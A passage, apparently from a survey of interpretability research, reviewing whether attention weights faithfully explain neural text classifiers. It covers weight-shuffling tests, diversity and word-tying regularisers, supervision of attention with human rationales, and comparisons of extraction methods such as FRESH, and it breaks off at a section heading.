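| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI (inference) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI (inference) | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

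The paper's text gives an average relative drop of 0.1% on single-text tasks when attention weights are uniform in both training and testing, but the drop calculated from its table is about 0.6%. Both figures are much smaller than the losses on inference and translation.

Training a model with uniform weights tests whether the task requires attention, and the small loss on IMDB shows that IMDB does not. Imposing uniform weights after training tests how much an existing model depends on its learned weights. The loss in that case was 6.3 points on IMDB and Yelp, so these models did use attention to some extent, even though they could have learned to perform almost as well without it.

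The drop on SNLI comes partly from the model's design. The classifier receives only a weighted average of the premise's hidden states, so the hypothesis can affect the prediction only through the attention weights. When the weights are uniform, the hypothesis has no effect. Accuracy fell to 33.9% on SNLI, about the same as guessing among three classes, and to 34.5% on MultiNLI.

This shows that the attention weights on SNLI carry information the classifier needs, but not that the premise word with the largest weight is the main reason for the answer. A classifier that also received the hypothesis directly might depend much less on attention for the same task.

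In translation, too, some predictions stay the same after large changes to the attention weights. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that a model could still produce most of its output words when it attended to a single hidden state from the source sentence. A large drop in the overall translation score therefore does not mean that attention explains every word.

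### Relevant words and correct predictions

Vashishth and colleagues also had annotators inspect attention weights on IMDB and on bAbI, a set of questions about very short stories. For each task, the annotators saw a mix of 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights, and judged whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the prediction. They agreed closely, with a kappa above 0.8 on both tasks.

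| Task and weights | Correct predictions | Top words relevant |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 91% | 84% |
| IMDB, shuffled | 84% | 12% |
| bAbI, original | 98% | 98.5% |
| bAbI, shuffled | 24% | 22% |

On both tasks, the original weights usually highlighted sensible words, but the relevance judgements measure only plausibility. The change in accuracy is better evidence of what the predictions depended on. On IMDB, most predictions stayed correct when the relevant words lost their high weights, so a reader could easily overestimate how much those weights mattered. On bAbI, shuffling the weights made most of the correct predictions wrong.

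### Why BERT does not fit the one-text explanation

When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in successive layers of BERT, performance fell substantially even on single-text classification. They say the gate argument does not apply to self-attention, because each weight depends on both the token being updated and the token receiving the weight. This explanation is reasonable, and it implies that attention weights can matter even when the task involves only one text.

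The difference comes from what attention does in each network. An LSTM has already combined information from the words before pooling attention computes its weights, whereas BERT uses attention to combine it. If shuffling in an early layer makes "good" take information from "film" instead of "not", every later layer works with the wrong hidden states. The drop in performance shows that BERT depends on its attention weights, but not that the classification token's weights in the last layer identify the words that mattered.

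### Making hidden states more diverse

If similar hidden states make attention weights uninformative, training the network to produce more varied ones might help. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured the similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in a text:

conicity = (1/n) Σ cos(h_i, mean of h_1, …, h_n)

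Conicity is 1 when all the hidden states point in the same direction. For example, the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995. With attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, their average is (10, 0.8), and reversing the weights gives (10, −0.8), which is almost the same vector. The states (10, 0) and (0, 10) have a conicity of 0.71, and the same two sets of weights give very different averages, (9, 1) and (1, 9).

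Attention weights can matter even when conicity is high, because their effect depends on how much the hidden states differ in the directions that the classifier uses. In the first example, a classifier that used only the second number would receive 0.8 with one set of weights and −0.8 with the other, and could change its decision.

Across the tasks, ordinary LSTM states had a conicity between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways to reduce it. Their Orthogonal LSTM removes from each new hidden state the part that points in the same direction as the mean of the earlier states. Their Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary network but adds a penalty to the training loss:

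loss = prediction loss + λ × conicity

They also trained an extractor like the one Lei and colleagues introduced to find a short piece of each text from which the classifier could still predict well, and measured how much of the total attention fell on that piece. The table compares the ordinary LSTM with the Diversity LSTM and includes the accuracy of a network whose word vectors contain no context.

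| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Diversity | Accuracy, no context | Attention on extract, ordinary | Attention on extract, Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8% | 80.0% | 80.1% | 35% | 62% |
| IMDB | 89.5% | 88.5% | 88.3% | 47% | 76% |
| Yelp | 95.6% | 95.4% | 92.9% | 44% | 57% |
| Amazon | 93.7% | 92.9% | 87.9% | 35% | 40% |
| Diabetes | 92.3% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 74% | 83% |

On IMDB, the Diversity LSTM put more attention on the extract even though the extract was shorter (17% of the text instead of 22%). On Amazon, the extract was longer (24% instead of 16%), which may explain the small rise in attention. The comparison also assumes that the extractor chooses the right words, which joint training with a predictor does not ensure.

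The Diversity LSTM also did better on other tests. Shuffling its weights changed its output much more, and removing hidden states in order of attention changed its decisions sooner. Its weights also correlated more strongly with gradients on every classification task, with the correlation rising from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp. On SNLI, however, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

The Diversity LSTM's heat maps were also more plausible. On Yelp, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention, compared with 3.1% of the Diversity LSTM's. Computer science graduates who compared the two models' heat maps preferred the Diversity LSTM's in 72.3% of examples from Yelp and 62.2% of those from SNLI.

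Some of the improvement may come from ignoring context. On SST and IMDB, the Diversity LSTM was about as accurate as the network without context, so it may have learned to treat words almost separately. This is less likely on Yelp, Amazon and Diabetes, where the Diversity LSTM was clearly more accurate than that network.

Even when hidden states differ from one another, a state can represent words other than the one at its position. In Jain and Wallace's "waste of time" review, the state at "was" could contain evidence from "waste" and still point in a different direction from the neighbouring states.

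### Tying hidden states to their words

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, tried to keep each hidden state close to the word below it. Training a classifier gives it no reason to preserve individual words, because only the label for the whole text matters. They therefore added a penalty for the distance between each hidden state h_t and its word's input vector e_t:

tying penalty = (δ / T) Σ ‖h_t − e_t‖²

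Here T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. They also tried a second training task, in which the LSTM predicts randomly masked words. Doing this well requires hidden states that contain information about particular words as well as the label.

The table shows F1 for each model and how many points it lost when the researchers shuffled the attention weights.

| Task | Ordinary F1 | Loss | Tied F1 | Loss | Masked-word F1 | Loss |
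|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 5.0 | 83.5 | 18.0 | 82.8 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 3.9 | 95.0 | 14.6 | 95.2 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 14.1 | 91.4 | 43.2 | 91.5 | 66.0 |
| IMDB | 88.3 | 13.4 | 87.1 | 43.3 | 87.5 | 26.5 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 22.4 | 91.3 | 27.6 | 89.7 | 37.7 |

Both methods made the predictions depend much more on the weights, usually with little loss of F1. Simply attaching each word's input vector to its hidden state had a much less consistent effect. On IMDB, shuffling the weights then lowered the score by 14.0 points, barely more than in the ordinary model, presumably because the classifier could still rely on the part of the vector that contained context.

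To find out why tying helped, Tutek and Šnajder passed each hidden state through the final classifier on its own. In one film-review sentence, most of the ordinary model's hidden states, including those at neutral words, produced nearly the same probability as the whole sentence, so shuffling the weights among those states could hardly change the prediction. With tying, the probabilities at neutral words stayed closer to 0.5, where both classes are equally likely. On AG News, the average probability per word fell from 0.887 to 0.615 with tying.

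This is more direct evidence than the loss of F1, which can exaggerate the importance of the weights. On Anemia, with a different formula for the attention scores, uniform weights reduced the tied model's F1 from 91.0 to zero, meaning that it correctly identified no positive cases. This could happen if uniform weights pushed every patient's predicted score below the decision threshold, even if those scores still ranked the patients fairly well.

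Sensitivity to the weights also doesn't prove that the highest weights are on the right words. Tutek and Šnajder say their methods are not foolproof and call for tests on texts with human rationales, though such tests would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Adding layers made the ordinary model less sensitive again. On IMDB, shuffling lowered the score by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. With tying, the drops were 43.3, 41.1 and 21.3. Tutek and Šnajder consider these results preliminary because they did not tune the deeper models, but the ordinary model's pattern is what one would expect if each layer spreads information further.

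### Recent tests on transformers

*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) uses attention over recurrent encoders because preliminary experiments suggested that no single layer or head in a BERT-like model was likely to provide plausible explanations.

Combining attention across layers gives a somewhat informative ranking of tokens. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) tests BERT Base on AG News by removing tokens and measuring the effect on the prediction. With rollout, which traces attention back through the layers, removing the highest-ranked tokens first gave a score of 0.300, while removing the lowest-ranked first gave 0.184. A larger gap would indicate a better ranking. The paper's own method, which uses the network's activations as well as its attention weights, did better than all five competitors, including raw attention and rollout.

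*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) visually compared explanations of sentiment classification. Attention rollout often highlighted the classification token, punctuation and common function words, while Integrated Gradients more consistently highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". The Integrated Gradients heat maps are more plausible, but without an intervention, the comparison cannot show whether the model relied on those words or on the punctuation.

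*Contribution Weights* (2026) tests this more directly, though on language models rather than classifiers. It compares raw attention with a measure that also accounts for the lengths and directions of the vectors being averaged. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, removing tokens by this measure gave better results than removing them by raw attention at every removal rate. This supports the earlier objection that a weight alone leaves out the vector it multiplies, but the size of the advantage may differ in text classification.

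Film reviews are also difficult for other explanation methods. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests explanations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual knowledge, reading comprehension and IMDB sentiment. Its baselines include last-layer attention, average attention, rollout and several gradient methods. All of them did much worse on IMDB, where the evidence is spread across many tokens. Integrated Gradients had a total faithfulness score of 61.6 on reading comprehension but only 11.1 on IMDB. The paper's new method still scored much higher than the baselines, but these results come from the team that designed it. The gradient methods' poor scores suggest that replacing attention with gradients will not by itself solve the problem when a review expresses the same opinion in many places.

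## Training attention weights with human rationales

A developer can influence attention weights without redesigning the network by penalising them when they emphasise different words from those a person would mark. Bao and colleagues worked on this in 2018 to build accurate classifiers for tasks with only 200 labelled examples, too few for a network to learn good attention weights from the labels alone. They were not trying to find out whether attention explains a prediction.

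Bao and colleagues had reason to think that human rationales would not be the best guide for attention. In one experiment, they trained attention-based classifiers on large sets of hotel reviews, from 14,472 reviews for location to 150,098 for cleanliness, and used the resulting attention weights to guide a new classifier trained on only 200 reviews per aspect. Its accuracy averaged 89.98% over location, cleanliness and service, compared with 85.22% when human rationales were the guide. Someone with only 200 labels would not have these weights, so Bao and colleagues trained a network to predict them from human rationales.

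### Turning rationales into weights

The network learns from source tasks with many labels, such as predicting ratings of a beer's look, aroma and palate. It then handles a target task with few labels, such as judging a hotel's cleanliness. Its three parts train together.

The source-task model is an LSTM classifier with pooling attention. The source tasks share the LSTM, but each has its own attention and classification layers. Training reduces the prediction error, L_lbl, and produces attention weights α for every beer review. The rest of the system uses these weights as targets to imitate.

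The domain-invariant encoder learns to give beer reviews and hotel reviews similar distributions of vectors. It applies a linear layer to each hidden state, h_i^inv = W h_i + b. A separate network estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is roughly how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. Training lowers this estimate, L_wd. The shared LSTM also learns to predict each word from the words before it and from the words after it, which adds a loss L_lm and helps it represent both kinds of text. Neither loss needs labels, so the encoder can learn from unlabelled hotel reviews.

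The mapping network receives these transformed hidden states, the rationale mask, and a number for each word that records how often it appears in rationales for that task. A second LSTM with its own attention layer turns them into predicted weights α̂. The attention loss is

L_att = Σ max(0, 1 − cos(α, α̂) − 0.1)

where the sum runs over the source reviews. The cosine is 1 when the two sets of weights are identical, and the margin of 0.1 excuses small differences. Suppose the source-task model gives three words the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the mapping network predicts 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the cosine is 0.92 and the loss is zero. If it predicts equal weights, the cosine is 0.79 and the loss is 0.11. The whole system minimises

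L = L_lbl + λ_att L_att + λ_lm L_lm + λ_wd L_wd

The mapping network needs a rationale for every source review, and marking tens of thousands of beer reviews by hand was impractical. Bao and colleagues therefore took the source rationales from an extract-then-predict model of the kind Lei and colleagues introduced. The resulting method combines the two families, because the mapping network learns to predict soft attention weights from the extractor's hard selections.

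It also depends on the extractor choosing sensible words. An extractor that signalled the label through punctuation would teach the mapping network a relation that does not hold for human rationales. The five students who marked the 200 reviews for each aspect looked for short, coherent phrases that were enough to support the label. The extractor's training rewards the same qualities, which should help the mapping carry over from machine rationales to human ones.

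After this training, the mapping network converts the human rationales in the hotel reviews into attention weights. A new target classifier, with the same design as the source-task model, learns from the 200 labels and the mapped weights together:

L = prediction error + λ × cosine distance between its own weights and the mapped weights

The target classifier starts from the LSTM already trained on beer reviews. It needs no rationale to classify a new review.

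### Results with 200 annotated reviews

The table shows percent accuracy on hotel reviews. All four classifiers start from an LSTM trained on beer reviews and differ in what guides their attention.

| Guide for attention | Location | Cleanliness | Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.42 | 86.95 | 87.37 |
| Human rationales, copied directly | 82.10 | 87.15 | 86.40 |
| Mapped weights | 84.52 | 90.66 | 89.93 |
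| Weights learned from a large dataset | 85.43 | 92.09 | 92.42 |

Copying the rationales directly raised accuracy a little for location and hardly at all for cleanliness, and slightly lowered it for service. The results were similar when the source and target were both beer ratings. For palate, accuracy was 73.40% with copied rationales, 74.66% without rationales, and 75.24% with mapped weights.

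An earlier model, which weights each sentence by its probability of containing a rationale, outperformed direct copying for cleanliness (89.01%) and service (87.91%), but mapped weights did better than that model on both. The encoder contributed part of the gain, since accuracy for location fell to 82.36% without the Wasserstein term and to 82.47% without the word-prediction term.

Bao and colleagues also asked whether the annotators' time would have been better spent labelling more reviews. An attention-based classifier trained without rationales needed 800 labelled reviews for location, 3,100 for cleanliness and 1,900 for service to match the method's accuracy. Marking rationales roughly doubles annotation time, so 200 marked reviews take about as long as 400 labelled ones. On that basis, the method cut the time needed to annotate hotel reviews by a factor of between two and nearly eight.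 The calculation leaves out the time needed to label the beer reviews, which matters to anyone who doesn't already have them.

### Why a person's reasons make poor weights

The mapped weights were much closer to the weights learned from large datasets than the human rationales were. Their average cosine distance from those weights was 0.24 for location, 0.31 for cleanliness and 0.29 for service, compared with 0.52, 0.59 and 0.58 for the human rationales.

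Much of the measured gap could come from the way a rationale treats every marked word alike, so these distances do not show that the rationales and the attention fell on different parts of the review. For example, one annotator marked "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom" as the rationale for cleanliness, while the mapped weights favoured "clean", "cleanest", "rooms" and "bathroom". If the learned weights were equal on those four words and zero everywhere else, all of the attention would fall inside the 12-word rationale, yet the cosine would be only √(4/12) = 0.58, for a distance of 0.42.

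That difference matters to a classifier that averages hidden states. A person marks "and so was" because the sentence would be hard to read without it, but putting weight on those words may dilute the average. The hidden state at "cleanest" may already reflect the "not" before it. Useful weights depend on what the network has stored in each hidden state, which an annotator cannot know. Bao and colleagues add that annotators differ in what they mark.

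Better attention weights led to more accurate classifiers, which suggests that the weights help classifiers learn. The experiments don't establish whether the weights explain the target classifier's predictions, because nobody removed the highest-weighted words to see whether those predictions changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter left the same question open when they transferred LSTM weights to a word-level network.

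### Four ways to supervise the weights directly

Other researchers skipped the mapping and trained the weights on the rationales themselves. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, predicted how one person or thing in a sentence regards or affects another. Their LSTM with pooling attention minimises

loss = classification error + λ KL(A ‖ Â)

Here Â is the model's attention and A is a target that divides the weight equally among the rationale words. If the rationale is the single word "hurt", the KL term is 2.30 when that word gets a weight of 0.1 and 0.22 when it gets 0.8. If the rationale is "dissatisfaction over", the term is zero only when each word gets half the weight. If the model gives "dissatisfaction" 0.90 and "over" 0.05, the term is 0.86, although "over" adds little to the meaning.

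The experiments used two datasets: GFBF, whose labels indicate whether one thing is good or bad for another, and MPQA, which covers opinions in news text. Rationales average fewer than two words in GFBF and more than four in MPQA.

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, worked with sentences instead of words, using the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated. Their network learns to predict the probability that each sentence is part of a rationale. It multiplies each sentence's vector by that probability and adds up the weighted vectors to represent the review. The comparison model learns its sentence weights from the review labels alone.

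Mathew and colleagues applied the same idea to hate speech in 2021, training BERT's attention to match the human rationales in HateXplain, their dataset of social media posts. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, supervised a single one of BERT's 144 heads, using the classification token's row of weights. For a post of n tokens, their alignment loss is

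(1/n) Σ (a_i − r_i)²

where a_i is the attention on token i and r_i is 1 if at least half of the annotators marked it and 0 otherwise. They multiply this loss by 10 and add it to the classification error for posts labelled offensive or hateful. The weights sum to one, so they can equal the mask only when it contains one token. With four marked tokens out of 20, the lowest possible loss is 0.11, when each marked token gets a weight of 0.25. Equal weights on all 20 tokens give 0.18.

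Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, avoid this mismatch. Their model detects moral themes such as care or fairness in social media posts, using the language model Llama-3.1-8B. A selector gives each token its own probability p_t of belonging to a human rationale, with the loss

L_rat = −(1/n) Σ [r_t log p_t + (1 − r_t) log(1 − p_t)]

Since the probabilities do not have to sum to one, every word of a long rationale can score close to 1. A further term penalises (p_t − p_{t−1})², which favours unbroken phrases much as the switching penalty does in an extractor. The model then mixes the selector's distribution with the attention weights it already had:

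a_t = (1 − μ) a_t^base + μ a_t^rat

The model learns the share μ during training and uses a_t to average the hidden states. The rationale therefore guides the classifier without limiting it to the words in the rationale. The classifier also receives scores from a moral dictionary applied to the whole text.

### What supervision changed

Unless otherwise noted, each cell compares results without and with rationale supervision. "Rank" is a word's average position when the words are sorted by attention, so 1 is best. The most influential word is the one that lowers the model's confidence most when masked.

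| Study and data | Classification | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, GFBF | Accuracy 80.4% → 88.7% | Rank of a rationale word 8.0 → 1.6 | Rank of the most influential word 8.5 → 2.0 |
| Zhong and colleagues, MPQA | Accuracy 62.4% → 68.7% | Judges preferred supervised weights in 34.7% of cases, unsupervised in 18.0% | Rank of the most influential word 17.0 with supervision |
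| Strout and colleagues, film reviews | Accuracy 88.5% → 90.0% | Judges preferred supervised weights for 43.5% of reviews, unsupervised for 20.5% | No test |
| Eilertsen and colleagues, HateXplain | Accuracy 69.0% → 69.6% | Overlap score 0.130 → 0.539 | Comprehensiveness 0.447 → 0.417; sufficiency 0.057 → −0.013 |
| Fu and Rizoiu, MFTCXplain | F1 0.42 → 0.47 | Average overlap 0.14 → 0.62 | Comprehensiveness 0.04 → 0.25; sufficiency 0.20 → 0.02 |

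Plausibility rose in every study in the table, as expected when the training loss rewards agreement with human rationales. The gains in accuracy vary more. On GFBF, a small dataset, the model's attention was worse than random without supervision. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", it attended to "Medicare" instead of "hurt". Training with just 100 rationales improved accuracy on GFBF by about 2.5 points. The gain of 1.5 points on film reviews amounts to three of the 200 test reviews, and Strout and colleagues had picked the best of several training runs.

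Later work also found that supervision need not reduce accuracy, although it does not reliably improve it. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* reports more plausible weights with no loss of performance. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) tested whether human rationales with better sufficiency scores improve a classifier more, and the results did not confirm that they do. A developer therefore can't use sufficiency to predict whether collecting rationales will improve a classifier.

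The GFBF results are the best evidence in the table that supervision can make attention more faithful. The most influential word moved to second place on average in the attention ranking, and for wrong predictions its rank improved from 8.7 to 2.7. On MPQA, the same loss produced weights that people liked but that were worse than a random order for finding the most influential word. A reader going down the attention ranking would pass 69% of the total weight before reaching that word, compared with about 50% for a random order.

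Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer MPQA rationales are the cause, because they include words such as "over" that the model does not need. The test may also contribute, because it masks one word at a time. When several words in a long phrase express the same opinion, masking any one of them has little effect, so the choice of "most influential" word may be almost arbitrary.

Strout and colleagues measured only how well crowd workers thought the highlighted sentences supported the label. Unlike an LSTM with attention pooling, their network computes each sentence's vector separately, which has the advantage that evidence from a sentence with a weight near zero cannot reach the prediction through a neighbour's vector. In the small number of reviews that both models got wrong, the supervised model tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the unsupervised one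 more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct label. The supervised highlights may reflect those decisions more faithfully, but they would also make the mistakes harder for a reader to catch.

### Hate speech and the choice of head

Eilertsen and colleagues describe their explanations as more faithful, but only one of their two measures of faithfulness improved. The highlighted words alone became better at reproducing the prediction, while removing them lowered the model's confidence slightly less than before. This second change, a drop in comprehensiveness, is about one and a half times the standard deviation between runs, so it may be noise. Either way, faithfulness did not clearly improve, even though overlap with human rationales rose fourfold.

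The size of that rise also depends on the baseline. The 0.130 figure comes from an ordinary BERT classifier in earlier work. Without supervision, the chosen head in Eilertsen and colleagues' own model scored only 0.019. That head had evidently not been attending to the words people mark, and accuracy was about the same once supervision made it do so.

They also found that the method worked about equally well with any head in layers 6 to 11. They present this as robustness, but it casts doubt on the claim that the heat map shows the model's reasons. If training can make almost any head reproduce human rationales while leaving the other 143 unconstrained, the map may reflect the supervision more than how BERT classifies the post.

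On a second dataset of 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments, the supervised weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.454, while LIME's explanations of an ordinary classifier built on the same Portuguese BERT scored 0.909. Removing the words LIME identified therefore had about twice the effect on the prediction, but the two classifiers were trained differently, so the scores do not directly compare the explanation methods.

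Hate speech raises a further problem because people disagree about which words make a post hateful. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) report agreement of 0.49 between annotators on the rationales in HateXplain, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They retrained Eilertsen and colleagues' model with soft targets, which keep a graded importance for each word instead of a majority vote. Plausibility, measured by how well attention ranks human-marked words above the others, rose from 0.753 to 0.798. Comprehensiveness fell from 0.417 to 0.406, so representing human opinion better again did not make the explanations more faithful. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) instead trains attention on words that experts marked as expressing moral categories such as harm or betrayal.

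Fu and Rizoiu's results look much better, since plausibility and both faithfulness scores improved together. However, they scored the words chosen by the selector, which never learns to choose rationale words without rationale supervision. The unsupervised selector's comprehensiveness of 0.04 is therefore a weak baseline, and the comparison does not show whether the supervised selector explains the model better than ordinary attention or LIME would. They also measured changes in the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one, so the scores are less informative about the model's mistakes.

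### How the weights can change while the reasons stay the same

The film review from the earlier example mentions a dull script and wooden acting and ends with "3 out of 10". An LSTM classifier that relies on this rating has spread the evidence from it across the hidden states, so those at "dull", "wooden" and "3" have class scores of −2.0, −1.9 and −2.1. With attention weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the total is −2.07 and the probability of a positive label is 0.11. A person marks "dull" and "wooden", and training moves the weights to 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which changes the total to −1.95 and the probability to 0.12.

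The alignment loss is at its minimum and the prediction has hardly changed, so the classification loss does not penalize the shift in attention. The heat map now matches the human rationale, but deleting "3 out of 10" would still change the prediction and deleting "dull" would not. In this case, supervision has made the explanation less faithful. Tutek and Šnajder found the conditions that allow this in ordinary LSTM classifiers, where most hidden states taken alone gave nearly the same prediction as the whole text.

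Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, showed that something similar happens in a transformer. They trained a sentiment classifier on SST with an added loss that penalised differences between its top-layer attention and human rationales. They then explained the same classifier with methods that training had not supervised, including ALTI and DecompX, which trace information through all the layers. The table shows how well each method ranked human-marked words above the others, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance.

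| Explanation method | Ordinary training | Supervised top-layer attention |
|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Gradient times input | 50.7 | 50.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 |

Among the other methods, only ALTI's results changed noticeably, although all of them should have changed if the classifier had started to rely on the words people mark. A layer-by-layer check found that attention had become more plausible only in the top layer. That layer can attend to the marked words and still receive information from the rest of the text through those words' hidden states.

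The supervised classifier generalised somewhat better. Its F1 on film reviews from another dataset rose from 91.0 to 93.1, mostly because fewer of the 15 training runs turned out badly. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on plausible words does not seem to be the cause of this improvement, so accuracy gains in other studies are not necessarily a sign of better reasons.

They could make the classifier rely on those words by supervising rollout, which depends on every layer, and forcing its alignment loss to stay low. The ALTI score rose to 87.9 and the DecompX score to 76.9. But F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST, and it also fell on all four sets of reviews from other sources. The classifier no longer used some helpful evidence that people do not mark, like the evidence Zaidan and colleagues had found outside the rationales.

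## The two approaches compared in experiments

The first direct comparison of extraction and attention also relied on human annotation. In 2016, Lei and colleagues trained an attention classifier on the same beer reviews as their extract-then-predict model and took its highest-weighted words as its explanation. They also tested a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier that gives each word or pair of neighbouring words a fixed score. All the methods selected 13% or 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate. The table shows the percentage of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect.

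| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Independent extractor | 94.8 | 93.8 | 79.3 |
| Recurrent extractor | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

In a review of average length (145 words), the recurrent extractor would select less than one word from the wrong sentences for appearance, while the attention model would select almost four. For smell, the extractor would select about half a word from the wrong sentences and the attention model just over one.

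These figures measure agreement with annotators, not faithfulness. A heat map that accurately shows which words the model relied on loses precision if some of those words are about another aspect. An extractor could score 100% while signalling the rating through which words about smell it selects.

The test also suited the extractors better. Their training penalised long and scattered selections, so they learned to pick phrases. If one word of a phrase is in the right sentence, the others usually are too. The attention model was trained without these penalties and used every word in the review to make its prediction, so its top 7% of words didn't have to contain enough evidence for the rating.

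### Training a new classifier on the highlighted words

Jain and Wallace later joined their critics, Wiegreffe and Pinter, to develop a method that can use attention weights without treating them as an explanation. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, call it FRESH. It has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on full texts in the usual way.
2. Use this classifier to give every word an importance score, for example its attention weight.
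3. Turn the scores into an extract of a fixed length.
4. Train a new classifier on the extracts alone, with the original labels. This second classifier makes the final predictions.

The third step can keep either the k highest-scoring words or the k consecutive words with the highest total score. In the earlier example, "The plot drags but the acting is superb", the weights were 0.50 for "superb", 0.20 for "acting", 0.13 for "drags" and about 0.03 for each of the other words. With k = 3, the first option selects "drags", "acting" and "superb", while the second selects "acting is superb", which leaves the complaint about the plot out of the new classifier's input.

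Jain and colleagues used BERT throughout and tried two kinds of score. One was the classification token's row of attention weights in the second-to-last layer, averaged over the heads, and the other was the gradient. For datasets with human rationales, they set the extract length to the average length of those rationales, rounded to the nearest 10% of the text. For the other datasets, they used 20%.

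Because the second classifier in FRESH cannot influence the extracts, the two parts cannot converge on poor extracts together, as they can in joint training. FRESH also needs neither REINFORCE nor Gumbel-softmax, since no gradient has to pass through the selection.

The table compares FRESH with two jointly trained models and with a classifier that reads the full text. The task in Evidence Inference is to determine from the abstract of a clinical trial how a treatment affected an outcome. The scores are F1 averaged with equal weight for each class, and each row gives the better of the results from the two ways of cutting the text.

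| | SST | AG News | Evidence Inference | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text kept | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Approximate words kept | 3 | 6 | 35 | 218 | 59 |
| Full text | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Joint training, REINFORCE | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Joint training, HardKuma | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.50 | not reported | 0.44 |
| FRESH, gradient scores | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
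| FRESH, attention scores | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

Using whichever kind of score worked better on each dataset, FRESH came within 0.01 of the full-text classifier on film reviews and MultiRC. The largest loss, 0.09, was on SST, where an extract of a fifth of an average sentence is only about three words. The extracts from film reviews are more than 200 words long, which is a lot of text for a reader to accept as the reason for a prediction.

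FRESH had a higher average score than joint training on every dataset except AG News, but part of its advantage is that its scores varied less between runs. On SST, the jointly trained REINFORCE model scored between 0.47 and 0.84 over five random seeds, while FRESH with attention scored between 0.80 and 0.82. The best joint run was therefore slightly better than any FRESH run. Joint training also needed an extensive search for good penalty weights, repeated for each new extract length.

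The experiment may also have put the joint models at a disadvantage. These models tended to select the whole text or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut the selections to the required length at test time. A predictor trained on much longer extracts then had to classify short ones. The team also kept BERT's lower layers fixed to save computation, which they note may harm methods such as HardKuma that replace the vectors of unselected words with zeros.

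### What people could do with the extracts

Jain and colleagues also showed extracts from 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC texts to crowd workers. Three people classified each extract and rated how easy it was to read, from 1 to 5. The table gives the accuracy of the majority answer and the average readability.

| Source of the extract | Film reviews, accuracy | Film reviews, readability | MultiRC, accuracy | MultiRC, readability |
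|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales | 99% | 3.82 | 87% | 4.16 |
| Random passage | 84% | 3.80 | 65% | 3.49 |
| Joint training, passage | 88% | 4.17 | 57% | 3.63 |
| FRESH, passage | 92% | 3.88 | 69% | 3.68 |
| Random words | 65% | 2.07 | 58% | 2.39 |
| Joint training, separate words | 84% | 2.90 | 66% | 2.19 |
| FRESH, separate words | 87% | 3.63 | 65% | 2.50 |

People classified 84% of the film reviews correctly from a random passage making up 30% of each review. With FRESH, they classified 92% correctly, a gain of only eight reviews. On MultiRC, the gain over a random passage was four texts. Passages had a clearer advantage over separate words, and they were more readable on both tasks and for every method.

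Human readers also provide a rough check for degeneration. If an extractor selected commas to signal positive reviews, the trained predictor could decode the signal but a crowd worker could not. People classified film reviews much better from separate words selected by FRESH than from random words, so FRESH's selections contained ordinary evidence of sentiment. This does not rule out that the selections also encoded the label in a way people could not read.

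### Why a FRESH extract need not explain the first classifier

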